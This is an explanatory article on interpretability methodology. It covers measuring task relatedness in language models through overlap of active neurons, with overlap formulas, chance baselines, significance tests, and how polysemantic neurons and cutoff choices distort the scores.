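# Neuron overlap as a measure of task relatedness: how polysemantic neurons and cutoff choices distort it

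## What is neuron overlap meant to tell us about two tasks?

Neuron overlap measures how much two tasks rely on the same parts of a language model. A researcher runs the model on examples of each task, lists the neurons that each task uses, and counts how many appear on both lists. A large overlap suggests that the model handles the two tasks similarly, and a small one suggests that it uses separate mechanisms. The method requires no training and gives one number for any pair of tasks. Interpreting that number is harder, because it depends on how the researcher defines a neuron and decides whether a task uses it.

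### What a neuron computes

A language model takes text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. Nearly all current models are transformers. These are stacks of layers, and each layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block, which works on each token separately. The feed-forward block also goes by the name MLP (multilayer perceptron), and the neurons are inside it. Su, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *On Transferability of Prompt Tuning for Natural Language Processing*, write out the older form of the block, which turns an input vector x into

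FFN(x) = max(xW₁ᵀ + b₁, 0) W₂ + b₂

Each neuron has one row in the matrix W₁ and one row in the matrix W₂. To compute neuron i's activation, the block multiplies x by the neuron's row of W₁, adds a constant from b₁, and replaces the result with zero if it is negative. The block then multiplies the neuron's row of W₂ by the activation and adds the result to its output. Each neuron therefore responds to one pattern in the input by adding a multiple of one fixed vector to the output.

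Newer models use a gated activation. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026), which studies the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, writes it as aᵢ = σ(gᵢ)uᵢ, where gᵢ and uᵢ are two weighted sums of the input and σ is a nonlinear function. This activation can be negative, so the rule that a neuron is on when its activation is positive no longer works. The paper therefore treats each neuron as two units, one for each sign.

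In both designs a neuron is one hidden unit with one activation value per token, best read just before the block's last matrix multiplication. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for circuits (small sets of components that reproduce a behaviour on their own) for subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. Circuits built from activations at this point were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from the block's outputs. They hypothesize that individual neurons have a significance that single output coordinates lack because the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately.

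### From a task to an active set

To get a list of neurons for a task, researchers run a batch of prompts, score every neuron, and apply a cutoff that turns the graded scores into a yes or no. The neurons marked yes are the task's active set.

The simplest score is the activation itself. Su and colleagues counted a neuron as active if its activation was above zero at the position where the model produces its answer. *SelectInfer* (2026), a paper on running language models on small devices, instead took the 40% of neurons that fired most. With that cutoff, separate batches of prompts from the same dataset shared between 58.6% and 69.5% of their active neurons, depending on the dataset, while different tasks shared 24–26%. Even batches from the same task, then, do not fully overlap. The meaning of the cross-task figure depends on how much two sets of that size would overlap by chance.

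Firing is not the same as mattering, though. A neuron may fire strongly on every prompt and have no effect on the answer. An attribution score tries to estimate the effect, that is, how much the neuron contributes to the model giving the correct answer. The usual way to get one is attribution patching, which Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, applied to 46 tasks in six models. It needs minimal pairs, meaning two prompts that differ in one detail which changes the right answer. "The keys on the table" calls for "are", for instance, and "The key on the table" calls for "is". The score for neuron i is

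attributionᵢ = (zᵢ(original) − zᵢ(alternative)) × ∂L/∂zᵢ

Here zᵢ is the neuron's activation on each prompt. L measures how much higher the model scores the right answer than the wrong one, typically as the score (logit) for "are" minus the score for "is". The last term, the gradient, is the rate at which L changes with the neuron's activation.

Suppose a neuron has activation 2.0 on "keys" and 0.5 on "key", with a gradient of 0.3. Its attribution is the difference in activation times the gradient, (2.0 − 0.5) × 0.3 = 0.45. A neuron gets zero if its activation is the same on both prompts, even if that activation is as high as 6.0, or if it has no influence on the verb. Han and colleagues sum each neuron's attributions over all the examples in a task and keep only neurons whose total is positive.

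The formula approximates the result of a slower experiment, activation patching, in which a researcher copies one activation from one run into the other and measures how much the answer changes. Patching takes a separate run for every neuron, and a large model has more than a million neurons. In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda replaced those runs with a linear approximation that needs two forward passes and one backward pass, and recommended using it to generate hypotheses that are then tested more rigorously.

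The approximation can be rough. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) found a fairly weak correlation (R² = 0.27) between attribution patching scores and true activation patching scores, though for connections between components rather than single neurons. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) identified two classes of failure that produce false negatives, in which a component that matters gets a low score. When measuring overlap, a false negative leaves a neuron out of an active set where it belongs.

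The prompts also limit what an active set covers. A minimal pair isolates whatever differs between its two halves and cancels the rest. In Nanda's example, the model must work out who received a bag in each of two sentences. Comparing them can reveal how the model keeps track of which name is which, but not how it recognises that the next word should be a name. An active set built by attribution therefore covers only the part of the task that the prompts contrast, and a researcher who contrasts something else will get a different set for what looks like the same task.

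The neurons that score above a cutoff then count as active. Han and colleagues kept the top 0.1%, between 1,311 and 2,523 neurons depending on the model, a far stricter cutoff than *SelectInfer*'s 40%. A neuron just below the cutoff is excluded, as is one that never fired. An overlap score is any number computed from the neurons that two active sets share, most often the Jaccard index (the size of the intersection divided by the size of the union).

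### What people want the score for

One use of neuron overlap is to sort tasks into families. Han and colleagues chose tasks from four domains (language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning). Overlap averaged 12.9% between tasks in the same domain and 3.0% between tasks in different domains. Given only the overlaps, a clustering algorithm recovered the four domains fairly well, with an adjusted Rand index of 0.78 (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance level). In a causal test, disrupting the top neurons of one task reduced accuracy by an average of 25.9 percentage points on other tasks in its domain and 2.5 points on tasks in other domains. This is decent evidence that their active sets contain neurons the model needs, despite the approximation's flaws.

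Neuron overlap can also be used to choose what to transfer from. Su and colleagues, the first to try activated-neuron overlap as an indicator of transfer, imagined a "prompt warehouse" of trained prompts for many tasks. A developer with a new task would start from the most similar prompt.

The most consequential use of neuron overlap would be to predict the effects of fine-tuning, the further training of an already trained model on a narrower set of examples. Fine-tuning might build something new, or it might adjust a mechanism that the pretrained model already has, in which case every other task that relies on the mechanism could change too. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) lists work in which fine-tuning strengthened an existing circuit for keeping track of entities, work in which it acted as a thin wrapper around existing abilities, and a case in which training on human preferences bypassed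 an ability and left it in place. Predicting which of these will happen before training would be very useful, but whether overlap can do that is a separate question.

### Three things "related" can mean

Two tasks can be related because they share words and subject matter. This is the least interesting sense of relatedness and the easiest to mistake for the others. Han and colleagues note that their physical reasoning tasks mention objects and materials while their social ones mention people and feelings, so a model that represented only topics might sort the tasks into the same groups. As one check, they ran GPT-2, an old model that represents word meanings but performs no better than chance on the reasoning tasks. Its neurons separated language from everything else but did not separate the three kinds of reasoning from one another.

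Tasks can also share a computation, and this is what "task relatedness" ought to mean when the evidence comes from inside a model. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) compares two tasks in GPT-2 Medium that have almost no subject matter in common. In one, the text describes two people, one of whom gives something away, and the model must name the recipient. In the other, the text lists coloured objects, and the model must give the colour of one of them. In both tasks, the model detects a repeated word and uses it to decide which item to copy, and the two circuits share 25 of 32 attention heads, or 78%.

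Attention heads are large components, however, and tasks overlap less when the units are smaller. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) measured the overlap between task circuits in both whole components and neurons. Circuits made of whole components overlapped substantially in every model, and in the Gemma-2 models one attribution method gave identical circuits for Boolean logic and the recipient-naming task. For circuits made of neurons, the Jaccard index never exceeded 0.19, except between two closely related question sets, where it ranged from 0.35 to 0.56. Sharing a large component is weak evidence that two tasks share a computation, because a large component can perform many computations.

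Finally, tasks can be related in that training on one helps with the other. *Collaborative and Efficient Fine-tuning* (2026) describes the usual tests: train on one task and then fine-tune on the other, or train on both together and measure the gain. Similar computation does not guarantee this benefit. In *Small Models, Smarter Learning* (2025), Both, Hoover and colleagues trained tiny transformers on arithmetic modulo a fixed number and recorded the smallest model that could learn each operation. Addition and alternating addition-and-subtraction use similar algorithms, yet learning them together did not reduce the model size needed. Adding multiplication to the training let a model 2.5 times smaller learn addition, though only when the modulus was not prime. They attribute this to multiplication pushing the model towards representing numbers by parity and divisibility, which addition can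 also use.

Whether training on one task helps with another can also depend on which of the two is trained. Momentè, Shopnil and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Knowledge Transfer Across Interactive Dialogue Games*, fine-tuned a model to give drawing instructions for a grid, which raised its score at describing grids in a different game by 20 points. Training on the second game instead lowered the score on the first by about 13 points. An overlap score such as the Jaccard index is the same in both directions, so it cannot capture this difference.

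### Polysemantic neurons, superposition and sparse autoencoders

A polysemantic neuron responds to two or more unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. That neuron could appear in the lists of neurons for both a reference-formatting task and a Korean reading task, even if the tasks have nothing in common.

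Superposition is a hypothesis about why some neurons are polysemantic, meaning that each takes part in representing several features (properties of the input that the network tracks). Under this hypothesis, a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction, which is a weighted combination of neurons. These directions interfere with one another slightly, but the network can tolerate this as long as few features are present at once. Because there are more features than neurons, some neurons must take part in representing more than one.

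The converse does not hold, because neurons can respond to several features even when there are no more features than neurons. For example, if one feature pushes two neurons in the direction (1, 1) and another pushes them in the direction (1, −1), both neurons respond to both features. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees would give each feature its own axis.

Bricken and colleagues give a different case with a single neuron that is either on or off. Each input has exactly one of four equally common features, A to D, and each feature is followed by a different token. If the neuron fires only on A, the model's average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires on both A and B, the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron, even though no features are in superposition. No analysis of this neuron's activation can distinguish A from B, whereas superposed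 features are recoverable in principle.

The usual tool for recovering superposed features is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that researchers train on recorded activations from the language model. It approximates an activation vector x as a weighted sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. The encoder computes the strength of each feature, f = ReLU(E(x − b) + c), where ReLU sets negative values to zero. The decoder rebuilds the vector, x̂ = Df + b. The columns of the matrix D are the directions of the dictionary features, and E, b and c are also learned. Training minimises the squared error between x and x̂ plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the entries of f, which pushes most of those entries to zero. Bricken and colleagues concentrated on a dictionary of 4,096 features for a layer of 512 neurons. A researcher can then build active sets from dictionary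 features and compute their overlap.

Neurons may not need to be replaced with SAE features in every analysis. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that a neuron's strongest activations are about as easy to interpret as those of features from transcoders, a close relative of the SAE, and that polysemanticity appears when weaker activations are included. How polysemantic a neuron looks therefore depends partly on the activation cutoff.

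### Two tasks and ten neurons

A hypothetical model has ten neurons and performs the two tasks from Merullo and colleagues, naming a recipient and naming a colour. Attribution gives the neurons these invented scores, and the cutoff keeps the four highest-scoring neurons for each task.

| Neuron | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient task | **0.41** | **0.38** | 0.03 | **0.29** | 0.02 | 0.06 | **0.25** | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
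| Colour task | 0.02 | **0.35** | 0.05 | 0.01 | **0.44** | 0.04 | **0.31** | 0.07 | **0.27** | 0.03 |

The active sets are {1, 2, 4, 7} and {2, 5, 7, 9}, which share neurons 2 and 7. Both neurons may detect that a word has appeared before. The model would then use that information to rule out the repeated name in the recipient task and to find the colour linked to the repeated object in the colour task, so the two tasks would share a step. But neuron 2 could instead fire on women's names and kitchenware, and neuron 7 on men's names and stationery, in which case the tasks would share two neurons but no computation. An overlap of two is also close to what chance would produce, since two sets of four neurons drawn at random from ten share 1.6 on average.

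The scores, the active sets and the overlap are the same whether neurons 2 and 7 do one job in both tasks or a different job in each. Disabling them would not distinguish the two cases either, because performance on both tasks would drop either way. Telling the cases apart requires looking at what the neurons respond to in each task.

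## How is overlap calculated, and how much arises by chance?

The two tasks in the ten-neuron example shared two neurons. Researchers turn such a count into a score by dividing it by a measure of the active sets' size, and different papers use different measures. A reader then has to compare the score with the overlap expected by chance.

### Formulas for two sets

Suppose *a* neurons are active for task A, *b* for task B, and *x* for both. The table shows the usual overlap formulas applied to two invented pairs of tasks. In the first pair, task A has 100 active neurons and task B has 1,000, including all of A's. In the second, tasks A and C have 100 active neurons each and share 30.

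| Score | Formula | A and B | A and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaccard index | x / (a + b − x) | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| Dice coefficient | 2x / (a + b) | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Cosine of binary vectors | x / √(ab) | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| Overlap coefficient | x / min(a, b) | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| Directional overlap | x / (size of one chosen set) | 1.00 or 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Intersection over k | x / k, when both sets have k members | undefined | 0.30 |

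The cosine measures the angle between two lists, one for each active set, with a 1 for every neuron in the set and a 0 for every other neuron.

The formulas give different answers about which task is closer to A. Jaccard and Dice rank C closer, because B's 900 other neurons lower its score. The overlap coefficient ranks B closer, and so does the cosine, by a small margin. The right choice depends on the question. The overlap coefficient measures how much of the smaller set lies inside the larger one, which is useful if task A might be one step of task B. Jaccard measures how close the two sets are to being identical. Dice equals 2J/(1 + J), where J is the Jaccard index, so Jaccard and Dice always rank pairs in the same order, and the choice between them is only a matter of presentation.

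Active sets usually differ in size because the researcher used a fixed threshold. In *How do Large Language Models Handle Multilingualism?*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) assigned a neuron to a language if switching it off changed the layer's output by at least a set amount on every document in that language. They count any row or column of a weight matrix as a neuron, including those in attention blocks. This rule can give two languages different numbers of neurons. Their overlap score is directional because it divides the intersection by the size of one language's set. They found limited overlap between English and the other languages, and concluded that English has many neurons of its own. But a low directional score can come from a large denominator or a small intersection, so it is hard to interpret without the set sizes.

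If top-k selection gives every set exactly k members, the choice of formula cannot change how pairs of tasks rank. Dice, cosine, the overlap coefficient and directional overlap all reduce to x/k, where x is the number of shared members, and Jaccard becomes x/(2k − x). Both expressions increase with x. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026), which compares sets of ten attention heads, points out that the size of the intersection alone then determines the Jaccard index.

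The choice of overlap measure changes how large the numbers look. Han and colleagues found an average Jaccard index of 12.9% within domains, which corresponds to sharing roughly 23% of each active set. Riemenschneider and Frank (2025), in *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression*, report that about one sixth of the top 500 neurons for a concept are the same in any two languages. That is a Jaccard index of about 9%, so this overlap is smaller than the one Han and colleagues found, even though one sixth is more than 12.9%.

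Averages over many pairs also need care, because the Jaccard index rises faster as sets approach full agreement. For example, suppose two groups each contain two task pairs, and every task has a set of 100 neurons. In the first group, both pairs share 50 neurons. In the second, one pair shares 10 and the other shares 89. The first group has the higher average share (50% against 49.5%), but the second has the higher average Jaccard index (0.43 against 0.33).

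A version of Jaccard also exists for graded values. For each neuron it takes the smaller of the two tasks' scores and the larger of the two, then divides the sum of the smaller ones by the sum of the larger ones:

generalised J = Σ min(uᵢ, vᵢ) / Σ max(uᵢ, vᵢ)

For the invented scores in the ten-neuron example, this formula gives 0.78/2.31 = 0.34, close to the 0.33 from the two active sets. In *Task-Specific Data Selection for Instruction Tuning via Monosemantic Neuronal Activations*, Ma, Shang and colleagues (2025) use it on dictionary features to find training examples that resemble a target task, and it worked better for them than cosine or Euclidean distance. The formula needs no cutoff, but the scores must be non-negative and on a common scale. If two tasks have the same pattern of scores but one task's scores are all twice as large, generalised Jaccard is 0.5, while the cosine is 1.

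### How much random sets overlap

Suppose a model has n neurons and set A contains k of them. If set B is another k neurons picked at random, each has a probability of k/n of being in A, so the two sets share k²/n neurons on average. For sets of sizes a and b, the expected overlap is ab/n.

Let f = k/n, the fraction of neurons in each set. On average, the two sets share f²n neurons and their union has 2fn − f²n, so their Jaccard index is about f/(2 − f). This is an approximation because the average of a ratio generally differs from the ratio of the averages. In the ten-neuron example, the formula gives 0.25 and the exact average is 0.27. With thousands of neurons, the difference is negligible.

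| Neurons kept | Share of each set in common by chance | Jaccard index by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.0005 |
| 1% | 1% | 0.005 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.026 |
| 40% | 40% | 0.25 |

The last row matches the cutoff in *SelectInfer*, which reports 24–26% overlap between different tasks. This overlap is not evidence that the tasks have anything in common. If it is a Jaccard index, random sets would overlap as much. If it is a share of each active set, random sets would overlap by 40%, so the tasks overlapped less than chance.

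At a strict cutoff, chance produces very little overlap. In the smallest model that Han and colleagues studied, an active set has 1,311 neurons out of about 1.3 million, so two random sets would share one or two. The average Jaccard index in that model was 11.1% between tasks in the same domain, or about 260 shared neurons, and 3.2% between tasks in different domains, or about 80, which is still far more than chance would explain even though these tasks are supposedly unrelated.

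The overlap coefficient expected by chance equals the fraction of all neurons that are in the larger set. If one task's active set covers half the model's neurons, a random set of any smaller size will score about 0.5 against it. A task with a very large active set can therefore seem to contain every other task.

All of this requires the right value of n, the number of units the researcher could have selected. Riemenschneider and Frank compared their one-sixth overlap with the more than 200 million MLP parameters of BLOOM-560M, a small multilingual model. But they selected neurons, and each neuron accounts for about 2,000 of those parameters, so n is roughly 100,000. Two random sets of 500 would share two or three neurons. The observed overlap of about 83 is still far above chance, but by a smaller margin than if n were the number of parameters.

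The average also says nothing about how much the overlap varies from one random draw to the next. The probability that two random sets of k neurons share exactly x of them is

P(X = x) = C(k, x) · C(n − k, k − x) / C(n, k)

where C(m, r) is the number of ways to choose r items from m. This is the hypergeometric distribution. Adding up the probabilities from the observed overlap upwards gives a p-value, the chance that random sets would overlap at least as much. For the overlap of two in the ten-neuron example, the p-value is 0.55.

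When small sets are drawn from a large pool, even a small overlap is unlikely to arise by chance. *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (2022) compares sets of 30 units out of 9,984. Two random sets of that size share at least one unit with a probability of about 0.086 and, by the same formula, at least two with a probability of about 0.004. An overlap of two would therefore pass an ordinary significance test, even though 28 of the 30 units in each set would be different.

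### The same attribute in two languages

Antverg and Belinkov (2021) made the best-known early use of this baseline in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*. They studied which units in M-BERT, an early multilingual model, carry grammatical attributes such as number, gender and tense. Their units are the 768 coordinates of the vector that a layer produces for each word, rather than MLP neurons, but the arithmetic is the same.

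For number in Spanish and number in French, 70 of the top 100 units in layer 7 were the same. Two random sets of 100 from the layer's 768 units would share about 13 on average (100²/768). The observed Jaccard index is 0.54, compared with about 0.07 at chance level, so the overlap is very unlikely to be due to chance.

But that result comes from Probeless, one of three methods used to rank the units. Probeless ranks units by how much their average values differ between labels, such as singular and plural. Linear trains a linear classifier to predict the label and ranks units by the size of their weights. Gaussian fits a bell curve to each unit's values and builds its list one unit at a time, always adding the unit that most improves the classifier's predictions. Linear gave less overlap between languages than Probeless, and Gaussian gave almost none. Someone who used only Gaussian would have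 concluded that the model represents each language's grammar in different units.

Greedy selection is a plausible reason for the difference. If several units carry the same information, adding another after the first improves the result little, and which one the method picks first depends on small differences in the data. The method could then produce different lists for two languages that rely on the same group of units.

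The methods also partly disagreed within a single language. Three random lists of 100 units would share 768 × (100/768)³ units on average, or about 1.7. The three methods' lists shared more than this in all 156 combinations of language, attribute and layer. In most cases, Linear and Probeless were the pair that overlapped most.

To test which list's units the model relies on, Antverg and Belinkov shifted the top-ranked units towards their average values for a different label and checked whether the model then produced the same word with only the labelled attribute changed. For Spanish number in layer 7, this succeeded for 25% of words with 30 units from Probeless, 26% with 50 from Linear and 20% with 40 from Gaussian. Probeless was the most effective in most of their M-BERT tests, but it also caused more errors of other kinds. This suggests that it selects units with several uses, which may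 account for some of its high overlap between languages.

Two reasonable scores can pick out mostly different neurons. *Readable but Not Controllable* (2026) looks for neurons whose activity indicates that a medical language model is hallucinating, and scores them using either raw activations or a second measure derived from activations. In BioMistral, one of four models tested, the two top-50 lists shared only one neuron. The top-500 lists shared between about 45 and 70, depending on the model. Both lists detected hallucinations about equally well. Random sets of neurons also did fairly well, with detection scores (AUROC, where 0.5 is guessing) between 0.76 and 0.86. When many different sets of neurons carry the information, low overlap between two lists is weak evidence that they reflect different mechanisms.

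### Correcting for chance

The simplest correction is to divide the observed overlap by the chance level. *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026) does this for units that help to distinguish AI-written text from human writing, with a separate set of units for each model that generated the text. The average Jaccard index between sets was 0.073 and the chance level was about 0.003, a ratio of about 24. The ratio is large mainly because the chance level is so low, so it doesn't mean that the sets share a large fraction of their units. The sets for MPT and GPT-2 shared 12 units and had a Jaccard index of 0.12, which means they had about 56 units each. For two sets of that size, sharing a single unit gives a Jaccard index about three times the chance level.

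The ratio of observed overlap to chance overlap also depends heavily on the cutoff. The cross-domain overlap that Han and colleagues report is about 60 times chance when they keep 0.1% of neurons and 4 times chance when they keep 5%, although the raw overlap is higher at 5%.

Chance-corrected indices instead rescale the score so that chance is 0 and identical sets are 1:

corrected score = (observed − expected) / (maximum − expected)

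The adjusted Rand index, which Han and colleagues use to compare clusterings, has this form. For two sets of k neurons that share a fraction s of their members, the formula becomes (s − f)/(1 − f), which is also the correlation between the two lists of ones and zeros. For number in Spanish and French, the corrected score is (0.70 − 0.13)/(1 − 0.13) = 0.66. The correction is tiny when 0.1% of neurons are active and large when 40% are. If all sets are the same size, the correction doesn't change the ranking of pairs, because it subtracts the same number from every score and divides by the same number. If the sets differ in size, the expected overlap varies from pair to pair, so the ranking can change. The maximum possible overlap also depends on the sizes of the sets. For example, a set of 100 and a set of 1,000 can't have a Jaccard index above 0.10.

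A significance test checks only whether an overlap is larger than chance would produce. For each grammatical category, *Same Neurons, Different Languages* (Stańczak, Ponti and colleagues, 2022) compared the 50 most informative units in each of 43 languages. On average, two languages shared about 10 of the 50 units (20%), while chance would give 3.3 in a layer of 768 units. The paper used a permutation test, which estimates chance overlap by repeated random shuffling and counts how often the shuffled overlap matches or exceeds the real one. The null hypothesis was that each language's set is an independent random draw.

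They also corrected for the number of tests. For grammatical number they compared 666 pairs of languages, and at the usual 5% level about 33 of those would look significant even if every overlap were random. The Holm–Bonferroni method prevents this by requiring much smaller p-values when there are many tests. By the hypergeometric formula, 7 shared units out of 50 would be significant in a single test, but the method's strictest step with 666 pairs requires 12. After correction, 40% of pairs in M-BERT were significant for number and 10% for grammatical case. A pair that fails this test may still overlap more than chance, so these percentages are better read as lower bounds on the share of pairs that do.

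Neither a corrected index nor a test against random sets accounts for the limited number of prompts. Different prompts for the same tasks would change the active sets somewhat, and therefore the score. In *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025) address a similar problem in matching neurons to concepts in vision models. They resample the inputs many times and check whether the match stays the same. The same procedure would work for task overlap, by resampling the prompts, rebuilding both active sets and measuring how much the score changes.

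### Comparing scores without a cutoff

We can also correlate the two tasks' scores across all neurons, without selecting active sets. Riemenschneider and Frank did this alongside their top-500 overlap. They scored each neuron by how well its activation predicts that a sentence contains a concept, such as "earthquake", and computed the Pearson correlation between the scores in two languages. The correlation and the overlap rose together during training, which is some evidence that the choice of 500 did not create the trend.

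Pearson correlation assumes that the sizes of the scores are meaningful, and a few extreme neurons can dominate it. Rank correlation (Spearman's or Kendall's) avoids this by using only the order of the neurons, but it weights the order of unimportant neurons as heavily as the order of important ones. Suppose two tasks have exactly the same top 0.1% of neurons, with the rest in random order. The Jaccard index of their active sets is 1, while Spearman's correlation is about 0.003. Rank correlation over all neurons therefore suits tasks that rely on a large part of the model, but it can miss a small shared mechanism.

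### When some neurons are more likely to be selected

The k²/n formula, the hypergeometric p-value and the test that Stańczak and colleagues used all assume a uniform null, meaning that every neuron is equally likely to end up in an active set. If some neurons are active in far more tasks than others, unrelated tasks will share more than k²/n neurons, and the excess will test as significant.

Published results give reason to doubt the assumption. In XLM-R, another multilingual model, Antverg and Belinkov found that every combination of language and attribute overlapped with every other at least as much as chance predicts, and usually more, even when both the language and the attribute differed. *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* reports that in XGLM, a multilingual model that generates text, overlap between languages was significantly above chance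 for every pair of sentence structures, but two languages shared no more neurons for the same structure than for different ones. The above-chance overlap therefore doesn't show that the languages share mechanisms specific to each structure.

Comparing overlaps with one another, as well as with random sets, avoids much of this problem. Han and colleagues kept the active sets fixed and shuffled the tasks' domain labels 10,000 times, measuring the gap between within-domain and cross-domain overlap each time. The real gap was larger than almost any shuffled one (p < 0.0001). Neurons that are active in every task raise both kinds of overlap, so they cannot produce the gap by themselves.

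This test assumes that the tasks are interchangeable if the domains do not matter, but some of the 46 tasks are close variants. For example, two-number addition and subtraction appears once in digits and once in words. Shuffling the labels separates such variants, so a few groups of near-duplicates could make the gap look significant even if the other tasks in each domain had little in common. The test also compares groups of tasks, so it cannot show whether a particular pair is related.

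## How do polysemantic neurons make unrelated tasks look related?

If task A uses one of a polysemantic neuron's features and task B uses another, the neuron is in both active sets. This raises the overlap score even though the tasks share no computation. The size of the increase depends on how many neurons each feature involves and how many features each task uses. A simple model illustrates this, using invented numbers rather than data from a real network.

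### A model of accidental overlap

Suppose every feature involves a random share s of the neurons, and a task uses F features. A neuron stays out of the task's active set only if all F features miss it, which has probability (1 − s)^F. The neuron is therefore active for the task with probability

p = 1 − (1 − s)^F

If two tasks share no features, their active sets overlap like random sets that each contain a fraction p of the neurons, so their expected Jaccard index is about p/(2 − p). The table uses s = 0.002, so each feature involves 20 of the 10,000 neurons.

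| Features each task uses | Neurons active for each task | Jaccard index with no feature in common |
|---|---|---|
| 50 and 50 | 9.5% and 9.5% | 0.05 |
| 50 and 200 | 9.5% and 33% | 0.08 |
| 200 and 200 | 33% and 33% | 0.20 |

If every neuron served only one feature, all three scores would be zero.

Polysemantic neurons inflate overlap more for broad tasks than for narrow ones, so they can change how pairs rank as well as raise every score. Suppose two narrow tasks use 50 features each and share 10 of them. A neuron is active for both tasks if one of the shared features involves it, or if each task activates it through some other feature. The pair's expected Jaccard index is 0.16, which is lower than the 0.20 for two broad tasks that share no features. The narrow tasks would have to share at least 14 features to rank higher.

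Real collections mix narrow and broad tasks. Among the 46 tasks that Han and colleagues compared, one Python task consists only of if/else statements, while another mixes five kinds of control flow. With a fixed threshold, the mixed task would probably get the larger active set. They used top-k selection, which makes all the sets the same size, so breadth can't change the chance overlap. For one figure, they also rescaled the whole matrix of overlaps until every row and column summed to one, to even out differences between tasks with broad and narrow attribution profiles. But rescaling also lowers the scores of a task that really shares computation with many others. They based all their statistics on the raw overlaps.

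The ordinary correction for chance removes this inflation only when features are spread evenly over the neurons.

### When a few neurons serve many tasks

Let a neuron's usage rate u be the share of tasks that have it in their active sets. For two unrelated tasks, the neuron is in both sets with probability u² and in at least one with probability 2u − u². Adding these up over all neurons gives

expected J ≈ Σ uᵢ² / Σ (2uᵢ − uᵢ²)

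Suppose 10% of the neurons are each active for half of all tasks, and the other 90% are each active for one task in twenty. The average usage rate is 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.095, about the same as for the narrow tasks above. The average of the squares is 0.1 × 0.25 + 0.9 × 0.0025 = 0.02725. The expected Jaccard index is then 0.02725/(0.19 − 0.02725), or about 0.17. If every neuron had a usage rate of 0.095, the index would be 0.05.

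The average of the squares equals the square of the average plus the variance, so any difference in how widely neurons are used raises the expected overlap. In this example, the widely used 10% of neurons make up 92% of the shared neurons.

In a network of 10,000 neurons with these usage rates, each task has about 950 active neurons, and two unrelated tasks share about 270 of them. Random sets of that size would share 90 on average, with a standard deviation of about 9. Practically every pair of tasks would therefore pass an ordinary significance test.

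At a strict cutoff, very few widely used neurons are enough to make unrelated tasks look related. In the smallest model that Han and colleagues studied, tasks from different domains shared about 80 neurons on average. A group of 320 of the model's roughly 1.3 million neurons, each in half of all active sets, would produce that overlap on its own (320 × 0.5² = 80). The average overlap can't show whether such a group exists.

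Most direct measurements of neuron usage come from engineers deciding which neurons to keep in fast memory. *PowerInfer* (Song, Mi and colleagues, 2023) recorded activations on about a million tokens of Wikipedia. In a feed-forward block of OPT-30B, an older model that uses ReLU, 26% of the neurons accounted for 80% of the activations. In two versions of LLaMA2-70B with gated activations, it took 43% and 69% of the neurons. By the sum of squares, two unrelated tokens in OPT-30B should share at least 2.5 times as many active neurons as they would if all neurons were used equally. In the 69% model, they should share at least 1.06 times as many. Different tasks also shared most of their frequently used neurons in OPT-30B, where the 20% that fired most often overlapped by more than 90% across datasets that test knowledge, truthfulness and reasoning.

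Attribution scores measure how much a neuron contributes to the answer rather than how often it fires, but they can be just as lopsided. Onami, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning*, took the top 0.5% of neurons for each of seven tasks: three legal benchmarks, school mathematics, medical questions, everyday physics and translation. They counted the neurons that appeared in all seven sets. The last column shows the minimum Jaccard index that each count implies for any two of the tasks.

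| Model | Neurons per task | In all seven sets | Lowest possible Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5,570 | 2,055 | 0.23 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 5,488 | 1,078 | 0.11 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 9,338 | 1,310 | 0.08 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 4,945 | 359 | 0.04 |
| Qwen3-8B | 5,529 | 316 | 0.03 |
| Qwen3-14B | 8,396 | 474 | 0.03 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1,305 | 0 | 0 |

If the sets were chosen at random, two of them would have a Jaccard index of 0.0025, and essentially no neurons would appear in all seven. In Llama-3.1-8B, translation and Chinese law can't score below 0.23, so a score of 0.23 there is no evidence that the tasks are related, though it would be in Qwen3-8B.

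Two features of Onami and colleagues' method affect these counts. First, they include parts of the attention blocks among their neurons, and in Llama and Olmo most of the high scorers are there. Second, they score each neuron by activation times gradient, which compares the neuron with a silent one, so a neuron that does the same thing on every prompt can get a high score. The minimal pairs that Han and colleagues used would cancel out such a neuron, so scoring neurons by a contrast already filters out some widely used neurons.

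### Comparing how strongly a neuron fires

An active set records only whether each neuron is active, not how strongly it fires, in which direction, or on which inputs. If a polysemantic neuron fires weakly for one feature and strongly for another, its activation values could distinguish two tasks even though the neuron appears in both active sets.

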